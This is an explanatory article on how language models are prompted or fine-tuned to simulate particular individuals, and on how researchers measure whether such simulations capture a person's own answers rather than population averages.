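# Persona prompting and fine-tuning as models of particular individuals

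## How a language model is made to stand in for one person

Researchers and companies use two methods to make a large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT and Claude, answer like a particular real person. In persona prompting, they give the model information about the person and instruct it to answer as that person. In fine-tuning, they train the model further on chosen data, which changes the model itself. Researchers call the result a "digital twin", a "surrogate" or a "generative agent". Here, "simulated person" means any of these, and "profile" means whatever information about the person is used to create one. It is still unclear whether a simulated person reproduces only what the person would say on a questionnaire, or also how they act, what they value, why they change their mind and how they group ideas together.

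Market research supplies much of the demand. *Aplaud* (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2026) names YouGov and Kantar among the firms that already sell synthetic survey answers. In the typical use it describes, a company thinks of a new question for an old survey but cannot easily reach the original respondents again. Social scientists hope to test public health messages and policies on simulated people first, which is the main use in Stanford HAI's policy brief *Simulating Human Behavior with AI Agents* (2025). *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (Peng, Gui and colleagues, 2025) also mentions programs that would negotiate, work or date on someone's behalf. Errors in opposite directions cancel out in a poll of a thousand people, but not when a program negotiates one person's lease, and that person has to live with the result. A very good likeness could also help a fraudster. *A Survey on Personalized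 Alignment* (Guan, Wu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of phishing messages written to fit a victim's inferred preferences.

Suppose a language model must predict whether Denise, an invented 52-year-old school bus driver in Ohio, would support a law that caps yearly rent increases. The model receives the transcript of a two-hour interview about her life, in which rent control never comes up. She says that a landlord evicted her family when she was nine, that she now rents out the upper floor of her house and relies on the income, and that she doesn't think much of the city council. Like many people's histories, hers gives conflicting evidence, since the eviction might lead her to support the law and the rental income might lead her to oppose it.

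### Continuing a text

Given some text, a language model computes a probability for every possible next token, which is a word or part of a word. *Out of One, Many* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2022) gives the example that "home" is likely to follow "Can you come" and "bananas" is not, while the reverse is true after "Can you eat". Software picks one of the likely tokens, adds it to the text, and runs the model again on the longer text. The model is a conditional distribution, $p(x_n \mid x_1, \dots, x_{n-1})$, where everything to the right of the bar is the context.

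Denise's transcript gives the model additional context for the question about rent caps. It shifts the probabilities of "yes" and "no" from those the model would assign without the transcript toward the answer that someone who had said those things would plausibly give.

*The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026), from Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, offers an account of why the shift might amount to more than word association. Developers first train a model to predict the next piece of text in an enormous number of documents, which are full of people. The model can better predict the next post in a forum quarrel if it tracks what each participant wants, believes and sounds like. On this account, the model therefore learns to simulate many characters, or personas. A later phase, post-training, refines one of them, the helpful "Assistant" that users meet. Marks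 and colleagues say they are unsure how complete the account is. If it is roughly right, a simulated Denise could go wrong where her transcript lacks information, because the model has to draw on something else there, perhaps its general picture of women like her or the habits of the Assistant.

*AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024) identifies at least two processes that turn an interview into a prediction. In retrieval, the model (Claude Opus 5.5 in the current version of the study) finds the answer in the transcript, perhaps in a story about another subject. In inference, it combines what the person said with general knowledge. For example, a participant who mentions being a full-time student probably has no workplace supervisor. The interviews contained the answer to about one in ten scored survey items and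 a basis for inferring the answer to about four in ten. Denise's view on rent caps has to be inferred, and the inference is shaky.

### Prompting and fine-tuning

A persona prompt usually contains an instruction, the profile and the question. One such prompt, used with a small version of Google's Gemini in *AI-Moderated Interviews for Market Research and Digital Twins Calibration* (2026), opens with "You are the Digital Twin of a specific human" and includes an instruction to treat the person's data as evidence of behaviour rather than as a script. The prompt does not change the model itself, so the same model can stand in for a different person in the next request.

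The wording of a persona prompt can change a model's answers. *The Prompt Makes the Person(a)* (Lutz, Sen and colleagues, 2025) sorts the prompts of 47 earlier papers by how they assign the role ("You are a Hispanic woman", "Think of a Hispanic woman", or a mock interview) and how they signal demographics (a description, a labelled category, or just a name such as "Ms. Hernandez"). It tests all nine combinations on five open models from the Llama 3, OLMo 2 and Gemma 3 families. Mock interviews and names produced less stereotyped text and opinions closer to those of the real groups. The study tested groups rather than individuals, and its models are now old. Still, two prompts with identical facts about the same person could produce different answers purely because of their wording.

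Fine-tuning acts on the weights, the billions of stored numbers that determine how a model turns context into probabilities. Training adjusts them so that the desired continuations become more likely. A complete retrained copy for every person would cost far too much, so most work on individuals uses adapters, small sets of added numbers that sit on top of a frozen model. The standard kind is low-rank adaptation, or LoRA. It leaves an original weight matrix $W_0$ alone and learns two thin matrices whose product it adds:

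$$W = W_0 + BA$$

*Democratizing Large Language Models via Personalized Parameter-Efficient Fine-tuning* (2024) used a method called OPPU to give each user a private adapter trained on that user's history. An adapter of rank 64 for a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix has 524,288 numbers, compared with about 16.8 million in the matrix itself.

Half a million numbers per matrix is still a lot to estimate from the 20 to 40 answers that a survey respondent may supply. Li and colleagues therefore train one adapter on everybody, split it mathematically into shared directions $U$ and $V$ with strengths $\Sigma$, and learn only a small correction $C_u$ for each person:

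$$W_u = W_0 + s\,U(\Sigma + C_u)V^{\top}$$

Here $s$ is a fixed scaling factor. At rank 64, the correction has 4,096 numbers, which set how strongly this person weights and mixes directions that everyone shares. An optional extra term captures what those directions miss. In *Does Every User Need a Private LoRA?*, Sui, Malla and colleagues (2026) use as few as eight numbers per person, compared with 4.19 million in a private adapter. On their benchmark tasks, 32 directions learned from other users accounted for 54% to 68% of the change in a new user's adapter, while random directions accounted for under 1%. What is distinctive about a person must therefore lie in the remainder or in how the shared directions combine.

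Fine-tuning can also use quite different data, and this affects what anyone may conclude from it:

- Li and colleagues train on the person's own survey answers.
- Wigbels, Abusaleh and colleagues (2026), in *From Retrieval to Weights*, trained one adapter for each of 150 people on the web pages in that person's search history. Their model, the very small Qwen3-0.6B, learned to continue those pages, with no practice at answering questions.
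- Park and colleagues fine-tuned a larger model, Qwen3.5-27B, on other participants' profiles and answers, then tested it on people it had not trained on. Denise's interview would still go into the prompt. The weights would contain no Denise at all, only practice in getting from a profile to an answer.

Another option is a learned user embedding. *AI-Augmented Surveys* (Kim and Lee, 2023) represents each respondent in the General Social Survey, a long-running American survey, by a list of 50 numbers. The numbers start out random, and training adjusts them until, combined with 50 numbers for the question and 50 for the year, they reproduce the respondent's answers. The language model, Alpaca-7B, only turns the wording of each question into numbers; it never processes the respondent's list. Denise's list would be similar to those of people who answer as she does. The system could not use her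 life story, because it has no input for one.

### What goes into a profile

Profiles vary enormously in size and kind.

- Demographic facts. Toubia, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Twin-2K-500*, recorded fourteen: age, sex and race; the part of the country someone lives in and whether they are a citizen; schooling, job situation and household income; whether they are married and how many people share the home; their religion and how often they attend services; and their party and general political leaning.
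- A self-description. Park and colleagues asked people for a short paragraph about their background and personality.
- Survey answers. Toubia and colleagues put 500 questions to 2,058 Americans. Besides the fourteen facts there were 279 personality items, 85 on cognitive ability, 34 on economic preferences, 48 from classic experiments on biases in judgement and 40 on whether to buy a product at a given price. Peng and colleagues paste the lot into the prompt, some 128,000 characters per person.
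- An interview. Park and colleagues had an AI voice interviewer talk to 1,052 American adults for about two hours each, starting from life stories and moving on to social issues. The average transcript has 6,491 words.
- A combination of interview and survey.
- Records made for other purposes, such as the search histories that Wigbels and colleagues used, or the household surveys behind *Synthetic Personalities* (2026), which cover matters like employment, family and time use.

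The fourteen facts would omit both the eviction and the tenant upstairs. The 500 answers would probably omit them too, but would show how Denise behaves in a trust game and how anxious she is. The interview includes both events but no scale measurements. *Synthetic Personalities* describes every such twin as a "lossy representation", and what is lost depends as much on the profile as on the model.

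### Populations, groups and individuals

Argyle and colleagues started the practice of simulated survey samples. They wrote short first-person backstories from the demographic answers of real survey participants ("Politically, I am a strong Republican") and had GPT-3, an OpenAI model from 2020, continue each one. Because the backstories came from national surveys, the mix of simulated respondents reflected the electorate rather than the internet. They called the result a "silicon sample" and found that its answers varied between subgroups much as human answers do. They also wrote that the fidelity they claimed "does not imply that the model can simulate a specific individual".

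A model can reproduce a population's opinions accurately without predicting individuals well, and a model that predicts individuals better can get the population wrong. Suppose that 80% of 500 tenants and 40% of 500 homeowners favour a rent cap, so 600 of the 1,000 adults support it. A model that assigns "yes" and "no" at random within each group, in those proportions, gets the level of support right in both groups and overall. But it matches only about 600 of the 1,000 individuals, because within each group its answers are unrelated to each person's actual view. A simpler model that answers "yes" for every tenant and "no" for every homeowner matches 700 individuals but puts overall support at 50% instead of 60%.

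Three kinds of claim need separate evidence. A population claim concerns the overall spread of answers, a group claim concerns how answers differ between groups such as tenants and owners, and an individual claim concerns whether the model can distinguish a particular woman from others of her age, income and politics. *Using AI to Simulate the Behaviour of European Populations* (2026) addresses the first two without interviews or training records from any individual. Even a model that matches the average answer to every question can give a simulated person answers that don't plausibly fit together. *Simulating Respondents, Not Single Questions* (2026) addresses this problem by training a model to predict each answer from the same person's earlier ones.

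Some individual predictions are also harder than others. If other people in the survey have answered the rent question, a model can learn from those who resemble Denise. If nobody has, the model can rely only on the meaning of the question. Kim and Lee call this second case unasked opinion prediction, and their models did only modestly well at it.

Brunet (2026), in *Identity from the Outside*, distinguishes fidelity to a target person from generic human-likeness, and notes that a convincing fictional character passes a test of human-likeness. For example, a model standing in for Denise, a bus driver from Ohio, may sound like a real person to a stranger but get her opinions wrong.

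### Layers of fidelity

If the model predicts that Denise supports the cap, and she does, the model is faithful to her at the level of answers, meaning her stated preferences. That match does not settle whether it is faithful to her in other ways.

Denise may say in a survey that she supports a rent cap and then raise her own tenant's rent by 12%. A model could predict her answer but not her conduct. It could also fail to predict what she would give up for the principle, which is closer to what most people mean by a value than a survey answer is.

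The model might also reason differently from Denise, arriving at "support" from her party and income while she arrives at it from a memory of furniture on the pavement. If both are then told that caps have slowed building in other cities, Denise may not change her answer, because building was never her reason, but a model relying on party and income might. Brunet calls the way a person's experiences modify them "update dynamics", and treats it as a separate component from dispositions and memory.

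How a person organises concepts is hardest to see. Denise may group rent with wages and medical bills, as things that people with power do to people without it, while her brother groups it with zoning and dog licences, as things the council should keep out of. Both could oppose the same law for a time next year, but they would give different answers if an interviewer asked which issues go together. "Deep alignment with a person" is a working term, with no settled definition, for a match in values, reasoning and this kind of organisation as well as in answers.

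Evidence about one layer gives limited support for claims about the next. A simulation that reproduced Denise's whole map of concepts should predict many of her answers, but matching her forty answers is much weaker evidence that a simulation has reproduced her map, because many different maps fit the same answers.

### Two meanings of "underlying representation"

Papers on simulated people sometimes claim to have captured an "underlying representation", which can mean two different things. One is the way a person's mind organises ideas, such as how Denise relates rent, fairness, debt and government to one another. Psychologists infer this from similarity judgements, free associations or the pattern of answers across many questions.

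Inside the model, each layer computes long lists of numbers called activations as it processes text. Researchers can test what these encode, for instance by training a simple classifier, called a probe, on them. Marks and colleagues review such work and cite a study in which injecting the internal pattern for sarcasm or secrecy into a model's activations made the Assistant sarcastic or secretive. This is good evidence that models encode character traits and that the encoding affects output, though these traits are general rather than specific to one person. Persona prompting changes the activations without changing the weights, whereas fine-tuning changes the weights and therefore the activations too.

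A probe might decode "supports rent caps" from the activations of a model that has just processed Denise's transcript. This would show that the model encodes a prediction about her, which could be false, but it would not show how she relates the idea to her other ideas. Conversely, a model could reproduce her similarity judgements perfectly even if its internal workings were nothing like hers. The eight numbers that Sui and colleagues learn for each person are the model's representation of that user. They specify a correction to the model's activations and don't imply that the user's mind has eight dimensions.

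## How likeness to one person is measured

A simulated person may give the right answer because the model captures something specific to that person, or because most people answer the question the same way. If a survey asks whether landlords should have to repair broken heating, a model simulating one respondent will say yes, as she does, but it would have said yes for almost anyone.

The best-known figure in the field comes from *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024), the first version of the interview study. It reported that simulated people reproduced participants' survey answers 85% as accurately as the participants themselves did two weeks later. How much of that 85% reflects knowledge of individuals depends on how the score is calculated.

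As an example, three invented people each answer three questions on a scale from 0 to 100. The number in brackets is the distance between a person's answer and the average answer to that question.

| Person | Question 1 | Question 2 | Question 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90 (+10) | 40 (−10) | 20 (0) |
| B | 70 (−10) | 50 (0) | 30 (+10) |
| C | 80 (0) | 60 (+10) | 10 (−10) |
| Average | 80 | 50 | 20 |

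### Accuracy

For answers on a numerical scale, Peng and colleagues define accuracy as one minus the average error, with the error expressed as a fraction of the scale's range:

$$\text{accuracy} = 1 - \frac{\text{mean of } |\hat{z} - z|}{\text{highest possible answer} - \text{lowest possible answer}}$$

Here $z$ is the person's answer and $\hat{z}$ is the prediction. If someone answers 5 on a scale from 1 to 7 and the model predicts 6, the error is 1 out of a possible 6, so accuracy is 0.833. For multiple-choice questions, accuracy usually means the share of exact matches.

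A predictor with no knowledge scores well above zero. If people's true answers are spread evenly between 0 and 1, a predictor that always says 0 has an accuracy of 0.5, and one that always says 0.5 has an accuracy of 0.75. In the 19 new studies by Peng and colleagues, random answers scored 0.629. GPT-4.1 scored 0.734 with no information about the participants and only 0.748 with their full profiles.

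In the worked example, suppose a predictor gives everybody the averages: 80, 50 and 20. Three of its nine predictions are exactly right and six are off by 10, so the average error is 6.7 and accuracy is 93.3 out of 100. Yet its predictions do not distinguish A from B or C. A second predictor is always exactly 10 points too high, so it predicts 100, 50 and 30 for A. Its accuracy is lower, at 90, but its predictions preserve the exact differences between people, so it is the better choice for finding out which of the three is keenest on question 2.

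### Correlation across questions and across people

Correlation measures whether two lists of numbers rise and fall together, from −1 for perfect opposition to 1 for perfect agreement. It ignores constant errors, so a predictor that is always 10 points too high gets the same correlation as one without that error. Researchers compute correlation in two directions, which test different things.

Correlation across questions compares one person's answers with the predicted answers. With the question averages (80, 50, 20) as the prediction, the correlation with A's answers (90, 40, 20) is 0.97. It is 1.00 for B and 0.97 for C. The averages do this well because everyone gives a high answer to question 1 and a low one to question 3.

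Correlation across people compares everyone's answers to one question with the predicted answers. The predictor that is 10 points too high scores 1.00 on all three questions. Predicting the average answer for everyone gives no correlation because the predictions don't vary, and Peng and colleagues count such cases as zero. They prefer to correlate across people because social scientists usually want to know who is more likely to vote for a candidate or buy a product.

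Two methods can rank differently depending on whether correlations are computed across tasks for each person or across people for each task. In the current version of their study, Park and colleagues had Claude Opus 5.5 predict what each participant did in five economic games, such as how much money they gave to a stranger. Across the five games for each person, predictions from a short self-description correlated with the real choices at 0.57, and predictions from the two-hour interview at 0.48. Across people within each game, the correlations were 0.02 for the self-description and 0.11 for the interview. Predictions can score well on the first measure mostly by capturing which games draw larger amounts.

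Correlation across people can also mislead, since a model can rank people correctly and still misjudge all of them. Peng and colleagues illustrate this with two people of similar demographics who rate their lack of control at 2 and 4 out of 7. A model that has only their demographics predicts 3 for both and is off by one point each time. A model with full profiles might predict 3 and 5, which puts them in the right order but is still off by one point each time. Their data showed a similar pattern. On a question about lack of control, full profiles raised the correlation from 0.105 to 0.555 but accuracy only from 0.892 to 0.907.

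### The person as their own benchmark

People do not always repeat their own answers, and it would be unfair to expect a model to match someone better than they match themselves. Park and colleagues therefore had participants retake the survey after two weeks. The share of questions on which a person gives the same answer both times is their test-retest agreement, and the headline score divides by it:

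$$\text{normalised accuracy} = \frac{\text{share of the person's answers that the model matches}}{\text{share that the person repeats two weeks later}}$$

On 177 questions from the General Social Survey, GPT-4o given the interviews matched 68.85% of participants' answers, while participants repeated 81.25% of their own answers when asked again. Dividing the first figure by the second gives the ratio of 0.85.

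The ratio does not mean that the model captured 85% of what makes a person distinctive. Random guesses among the options would match about 27% of answers, for a ratio of about 0.33. Always choosing the most common answer would do much better. If 75% of people choose the most common answer to each question, and people give the same answer again 85% of the time, this strategy has a normalised accuracy of 0.88 without using any information about the individual.

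In *Item-Mean Surrogates*, Ahn, Mao and Lee (2026) reconstructed the accuracy test that Toubia and colleagues had applied to simulated versions of their participants. Predicting each question's average answer for everyone reached 92.6% of test-retest accuracy, while GPT-4.1-mini, with each person's profile in the prompt, reached 89.0%. In the first version of their paper, Park and colleagues compared interview-based simulations with simulations built from demographics and from short self-descriptions. That comparison is a useful test of what interviews add, but they did not include an average-answer baseline.

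The retest is also imperfect, because people may remember what they said two weeks earlier, which would make their opinions look steadier than they are. Park and colleagues compared their retest with published reliability estimates for 131 of the same questions, based on interviews two years apart, and found that answers were more consistent in their retest on 108 of them. They suggest that memory or the online format may explain part of the difference. If so, the benchmark is somewhat too demanding, and the ratio slightly understates how well the model matches the person.

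### Splitting an answer into its parts

Ahn, Mao and Lee deal with the problem by subtracting the average before they score anything. They divide each answer in three steps:

- answer = item mean + deviation
- deviation = stable signal + noise
- stable signal = person signal + person-by-item signal

The item mean is the average human answer to the question, and the deviation is how far one person's answer lies from it. The part of the deviation that persists when the person answers the question again is stable signal, and the rest is noise. The person signal is the part of the stable signal that comes from a person's general tendency to choose higher or lower numbers than others, whatever the question. It is a single number for each person. The rest of the stable signal is the person-by-item signal. Ahn and colleagues give the example of someone who likes jazz more than most people do but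 likes cilantro less.

A, B and C each average 50 across the three questions, so none of them tends to answer higher than the others and the person signal is zero. If they would give the same answers next month, every deviation in the table is person-by-item signal. Real surveys contain both kinds of signal, but a good likeness of Denise depends mainly on the person-by-item kind. Her general tendency to agree with survey statements does little to explain why she would back a rent cap and oppose a new bus lane.

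To score a model on deviations, Ahn and colleagues subtract the human item mean from both the person's answer and the prediction:

$$d_{pi} = z_{pi} - \bar{z}_{i}, \qquad \hat{d}_{pi} = \hat{z}_{pi} - \bar{z}_{i}$$

The subscripts stand for person $p$ and item $i$, and $\bar{z}_i$ is the human mean for that item. They then pool every pair of person and question in the dataset and square the correlation between the two sets of deviations:

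$$R^2_{\text{de-meaned}} = \text{Corr}^2(d_{pi}, \hat{d}_{pi})$$

The table below compares the measures. The third predictor gets every deviation right but is 10 points too high on question 1 and 10 points too low on question 3.

| Predictor | Accuracy | Correlation across questions | Correlation across people | De-meaned R² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Item means for everyone | 93.3 | at least 0.97 | none (no variation) | none (no variation) |
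| Always 10 too high | 90.0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 100% |
| 10 too high on question 1, 10 too low on question 3 | 93.3 | at least 0.99 | 1.00 | 50% |

The first and third predictors have identical accuracy, though the first contains no information about individuals and the third captures all the differences between them. The third row also shows that errors that vary from question to question lower de-meaned R² even when the model ranks everyone perfectly, whereas a constant error has no effect. Subtracting the model's own average for each question removes this penalty. For GPT-4.1 in Peng and colleagues' studies, that change raises de-meaned R² from 4.44% to 5.70%, so the penalty accounts for little of the low score.

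De-meaned R² can also be high when the predictions have the wrong size or direction. A model would score 100% even if every predicted deviation were a tenth of the right size. It would also score 100% if every deviation were the right size but had the opposite sign, because squaring removes the minus sign. When the score is high, the direction and size of the predictions therefore still need to be checked.

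### Why people have to answer twice

A single answer cannot reveal how much of a deviation is stable. If A answers 90 where the average is 80, the extra 10 points may be a settled view or a passing mood. Toubia and colleagues' participants answered 49 suitable questions twice, about four weeks apart, which let Ahn and colleagues fit a model with a separate term for each influence:

$$z_{pit} = \underbrace{\mu + \tau_i + \kappa_{it}}_{\text{same for everyone}} + \underbrace{\theta_p + \gamma_{pi}}_{\text{stable signal}} + \underbrace{\eta_{pt} + \varepsilon_{pit}}_{\text{noise}}$$

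Here $t$ is the occasion, $\mu$ the overall average and $\tau_i$ the effect of the question. The person signal is $\theta_p$ and the person-by-item signal is $\gamma_{pi}$. The other terms cover changes between occasions: $\eta_{pt}$ for a shift in one person's general level, $\kappa_{it}$ for a shift in everybody's answers to one question, and $\varepsilon_{pit}$ for whatever is left. Once the item averages are removed, the stable share of the variance equals the correlation between people's first and second deviations:

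$$r_{tt} = \frac{\sigma^2_\theta + \sigma^2_\gamma}{\sigma^2_\theta + \sigma^2_\gamma + \sigma^2_\eta + \sigma^2_\varepsilon}$$

Each $\sigma^2$ is the variance of one term. The result was 0.612, so 61.2% of the variance in deviations was stable over about four weeks and 38.8% was noise. The person-by-item signal made up 54.8% of the variance and the person signal only 6.4%, so people in this survey differ mostly in how they respond to particular questions. The proportions vary by topic. Noise was 25.3% on ten questions about participants' own support for policies and 47.7% on the 29 questions outside the policy task.

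If the noise in people's answers is unrelated to a model's predictions, the highest possible de-meaned R² for these questions is 61.2%. A person's own earlier answer would reach only about 37%, the square of the 0.612 correlation between the two answers, because it contains noise too. A model with perfect information about a person's stable views could therefore predict their next answer better than their earlier answer does, so a normalised accuracy of 1.0 is not an upper limit.

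Ahn and colleagues also measure how much of each kind of signal a predictor recovers. For the person-by-item part, the formula is:

$$\text{recovery} = 100 \times \frac{\max(\text{cov}, 0)^2}{\text{Var}(\hat{z}) \times V_z}$$

The covariance and $\text{Var}(\hat{z})$ use only the person-by-item part of the answers and predictions, while $V_z$ is the whole human variance around the item means. The formula replaces a negative covariance with zero, so a predictor whose person-by-item predictions tend to run opposite to people's answers now scores zero. Dividing the result by the size of the stable person-by-item signal gives the share of that signal recovered. Participants' own earlier answers recover 58% of the signal, and GPT-4.1-mini with a full profile recovers about a tenth.

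These shares rest on an assumption when participants answer each question only once, as they did in Peng and colleagues' new studies. For those studies, Ahn and colleagues borrow the figure of 61.2% and estimate that 47.8% of the variance is person-by-item signal. If the true retest correlation were 0.30 instead, the estimate would drop to 16.6%, and the same model would appear to have recovered a much larger share of that signal.

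Noise also affects how to interpret the spread of a model's answers. Peng and colleagues divide the standard deviation of the simulated answers by that of the human answers, and treat a ratio below 1 as a sign that the simulated people are too alike. That is a fair criticism of a simulated population, but the best predictions for individuals should vary less than real answers because they leave out the noise. With 61.2% of the variance stable, a perfect predictor of stable views would have a ratio of about 0.78. Adding random variation would raise the ratio to 1 but make the prediction for each person worse.

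### Controls

The item-mean baseline measures how well a predictor can do without any information about the target person. Ahn and colleagues divided participants into five groups and predicted each group's answers from the averages of the other four, so that no one's own answer was used to predict it. Excluding a person's own answer matters in small samples. In the worked example, predicting each answer from the average of the other two people lowers accuracy from 93.3 to 90. In all four datasets that Ahn and colleagues examined, the baseline was more accurate than the language model, by 1.1 to 2.9 points.

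A high accuracy score doesn't show knowledge of individuals, because this baseline, which treats everyone alike, can score higher. The baseline does need other people's answers to the question, which a company with a brand-new question doesn't have. Jia and colleagues (2026), whose work Ahn and colleagues discuss, left out such baselines for this reason. That is a sound reason if the aim is to choose a practical forecasting method, since the model made its predictions without those answers.

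Shuffling tests whether predictions belong to the right people. If the predictor that is always 10 points too high has A's predictions assigned to B, B's to C and C's to A, its accuracy stays at 90, but its correlation across people drops from 1.00 to −0.50 on every question. Rotating them the other way lowers accuracy to 83.3. Shuffling does not change the average or spread of the predictions for each question, so it cannot change any score that depends only on those.

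Ahn and colleagues shuffled GPT-4.1's predictions for 1,728 people among participants in the same study 10,000 times. Their sample was large enough for a shuffled correlation to settle near zero, which a sample of three is not. De-meaned R² was 4.44% with the correct pairing and never exceeded 0.036% after shuffling, so the predictions contain information about the particular people, though not much.

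That information could still be just age, income and party, because shuffling across the whole sample breaks those links too. Researchers can separate demographic information from individual information by running the same model with different profiles. An empty profile shows what the model answers by default, and a demographics-only profile shows what it infers from broad categories. In the same data, de-meaned R² was 0.10% with an empty profile, 2.19% with fourteen demographic facts and 4.44% with the full profile, so demographics alone gave about half of the full profile's score.

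A model given an empty profile can still score above zero on correlation across people. Peng and colleagues found an average correlation of 0.08 because some participants saw different versions of a question or were in different experimental conditions, and the model's answers varied with the wording. A correlation of 0.20 from a full profile is less impressive when the baseline is 0.08 rather than zero.

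Average scores can also hide which people a model gets wrong. Di Cursi, Boldrini and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models as Digital Twins*, had GPT-4, Gemma, Llama 3.1 and Mistral fill in a 60-item personality questionnaire as the people who wrote real Facebook posts. They compared the results with two controls: the same models' answers without the posts, and scores drawn from a published population distribution. They also calculated errors separately for people with low, intermediate and high trait scores. A model that always predicts a middling score is nearly right about the many people in the middle but badly wrong about the very shy or very anxious, for whom a personal likeness matters most. Models given the posts did not consistently do better than the controls, and they were generally more accurate for people with intermediate scores than for those with low or high ones.

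### What published studies have measured

Ahn and colleagues reviewed 77 papers on using language models as substitutes for human respondents. Of these, 52 were empirical papers that supported the practice. By the review's criteria, 35 of the 52 tested only averages or group-level results, and 11 also tested the distribution of answers. Only six compared predictions with each participant's own answers across several questions. All six averaged an error or agreement score over the raw answers, and none reported an item-mean baseline.

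Under these narrow criteria, a paper that compared one answer per person with a prediction for that person counted as group-level, even if it had tried to personalise the prediction. Some papers were added by hand because they were directly relevant, so the proportions do not describe the whole field. The 52 papers also exclude 16 critical ones, including Peng and colleagues', and some of those 16 calculated correlations across people.

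## How well a prompted profile predicts a person's answers

A profile helps a model predict a person's answers a good deal if it covers matters close to the question, but very little otherwise. Two large tests of persona prompting had seemingly contradictory results. Park and colleagues found that a model predicted people's survey answers much better from an interview and other survey answers than from basic demographics. Peng and colleagues gave a model about 500 answers per person and found its predictions no more accurate than those it made from fourteen demographic facts. The two teams used different measures and models, but the biggest difference was probably in the questions they asked.

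### Predicting survey answers from an interview

Park and colleagues recruited their 1,052 participants in 2024 through a survey company, with quotas for age, gender, race, region, education and party. The sample roughly resembles the US adult population, though only 2.3% had not finished high school, against a target of 10.6%. The researchers borrowed their interview script from the American Voices Project, which interviews Americans about their lives, so that they could not tailor the questions to their test. The AI interviewer had 99 scripted questions and added about 82 follow-ups per participant. Participants then answered the core questions of the General Social Survey, filled in a 44-item personality questionnaire and played economic games for money, and they repeated all three two weeks later.

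Some survey questions also appear in the interview, such as whether the person is married, so a model could score well just by copying answers from the interview. The researchers checked all 54,694 pairings of a survey question with an interview question and removed 27 survey questions that the interview more or less repeats, which left 150. With those 27 included, predictions from the interview would have been 72.4% accurate instead of 69.4%.

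Claude Opus 5.5 answered as each participant using five profiles. The demographic profile gave age, gender, race, ideology and party. The survey profile contained the person's survey and personality answers, except the answer being predicted and, when predicting personality, every answer about the same trait. The table shows the share of survey answers that matched the participant's own, and two scores for the "Big Five" personality traits (openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism). The first score is the average error on a scale from 1 to 5, and the second is the correlation between each person's predicted and actual pattern across the five traits.

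| Source of the prediction | Survey accuracy | Personality error | Personality pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most common answer, or average trait score | 59.3% | 0.65 | – |
| Demographics | 60.4% | 0.65 | 0.73 |
| Self-description | 59.7% | 0.63 | 0.75 |
| Survey answers | 69.3% | 0.49 | 0.82 |
| Interview | 69.4% | 0.57 | 0.83 |
| Interview and survey answers | 72.8% | 0.47 | 0.86 |
| The participant, two weeks later | 79.5% | 0.30 | 0.95 |

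Demographics add only about one percentage point to the score from always choosing the most common answer. The interview adds ten points, and the interview and survey answers together add 13.5, which is two-thirds of the gap between that baseline score and participants' own consistency. Unlike the models that Ahn and colleagues examined, these simulations clearly beat a predictor that treats everyone alike.

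A second test, with 200 participants, leads to the same conclusion. The model gave a probability for each possible answer, and the researchers compared its forecasts with a baseline based only on the whole sample's answers. A score of 0 means the model did no better than the baseline, and 1 means perfect prediction. Opus 5.5 scored 0.03 when given demographics, 0.21 with the interview, and 0.28 with both the interview and survey answers.

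Park and colleagues gave the model an empty profile to get its default answers. When the profile contained only demographics, the model's predictions matched those defaults 75% of the time and the real person's answers 61% of the time. With the fullest profile, which included the person's interview and survey answers, they matched the defaults 64% of the time and the person's answers 73% of the time. When the fullest profile changed the model's default answer, the new answer matched the person's 67% of the time, compared with 49% when the demographic profile changed it.

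The results were similar when the comparison was a demographic stereotype, meaning the model's prediction for anyone of the same age, gender, race, ideology and party. Predictions from self-descriptions agreed with the stereotype more often than with the person (75% vs. 60%), while predictions from the interview and survey answers agreed with the person more often (73% vs. 69%). A short paragraph in someone's own words apparently does little to stop the model from predicting the stereotype's answers instead of the person's.

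The correlations in the table make the personality predictions look better than they are. Those correlations are calculated across each person's five traits. Predictions from demographics reach 0.73 on this measure, yet their average error is no lower than if the model had given everyone the average score. When each trait is correlated across people instead, predictions from the interview average 0.56. They do track differences between people, but much less closely than participants' own retest, which averages 0.86.

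The 85% result reported in 2024 is now mainly of historical interest. Without the 27 overlapping questions, GPT-4o's normalised accuracy was 0.83, while Opus 5.5 scores 0.88 when given the interview and 0.92 when given both the interview and survey answers. Always choosing the most common answer would score about 0.75.

Several of the authors founded or part-own companies that build simulations of people. They collected the data before those companies existed but made the revisions afterwards. Other researchers can apply for the survey answers and the simulations' predictions, but the interviews remain private, so outsiders can check the scores more easily than rerun the test.

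### Finding an answer and working one out

Opus 5.5 also read 200 of the transcripts and judged whether the person had stated or implied their answer to each of the 150 survey questions. About one answer in ten was stated, and well over half were neither stated nor implied.

Some of the implied answers follow almost by logic. For example, a participant who hardly ever misses an election almost certainly voted in 2016. Others are less certain, as when the model infers a participant's view on the death penalty from her description of herself as very liberal. That kind of inference relies on what liberals in general think, so it is often right but would be wrong for a liberal who supports executions.

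The interviews stated or implied the answer to 70% of questions about facts and behaviour, but only 26% of questions about political attitudes and voting. Accordingly, predictions from the interview were 4.4 points more accurate than predictions from survey answers on facts and behaviour, while survey answers worked better for attitudes. Cohen's kappa measures agreement on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. On political questions, it was 0.16 for predictions from demographics, 0.28 from the interview, 0.36 from survey answers, and 0.41 from the interview and survey answers together. When participants answered the same questions again, kappa between their two sets of answers was 0.56.

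Part of the interview's advantage comes from answers that a model can find in the transcripts or infer from them. The interview tends to outperform the survey profile by more on questions that more transcripts answer directly, with a correlation of 0.51 across questions. In an earlier analysis with GPT-4o, the researchers removed the 30 questions whose answers a model could most easily find in the transcripts. The interview's lead over demographics was then 0.095, as a fraction of retest accuracy. It was still 0.080 after they also removed the 30 questions whose answers were easiest to infer.

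In the newer analysis, predictions from the interview were still five points more accurate than predictions from demographics on questions whose answers the transcript neither states nor implies. Park and colleagues don't know why. Many small hints may add up, even if none would be enough to base an answer on by itself. The labels for which answers the transcript states or implies may also be incomplete, since the same model that made the predictions assigned them.

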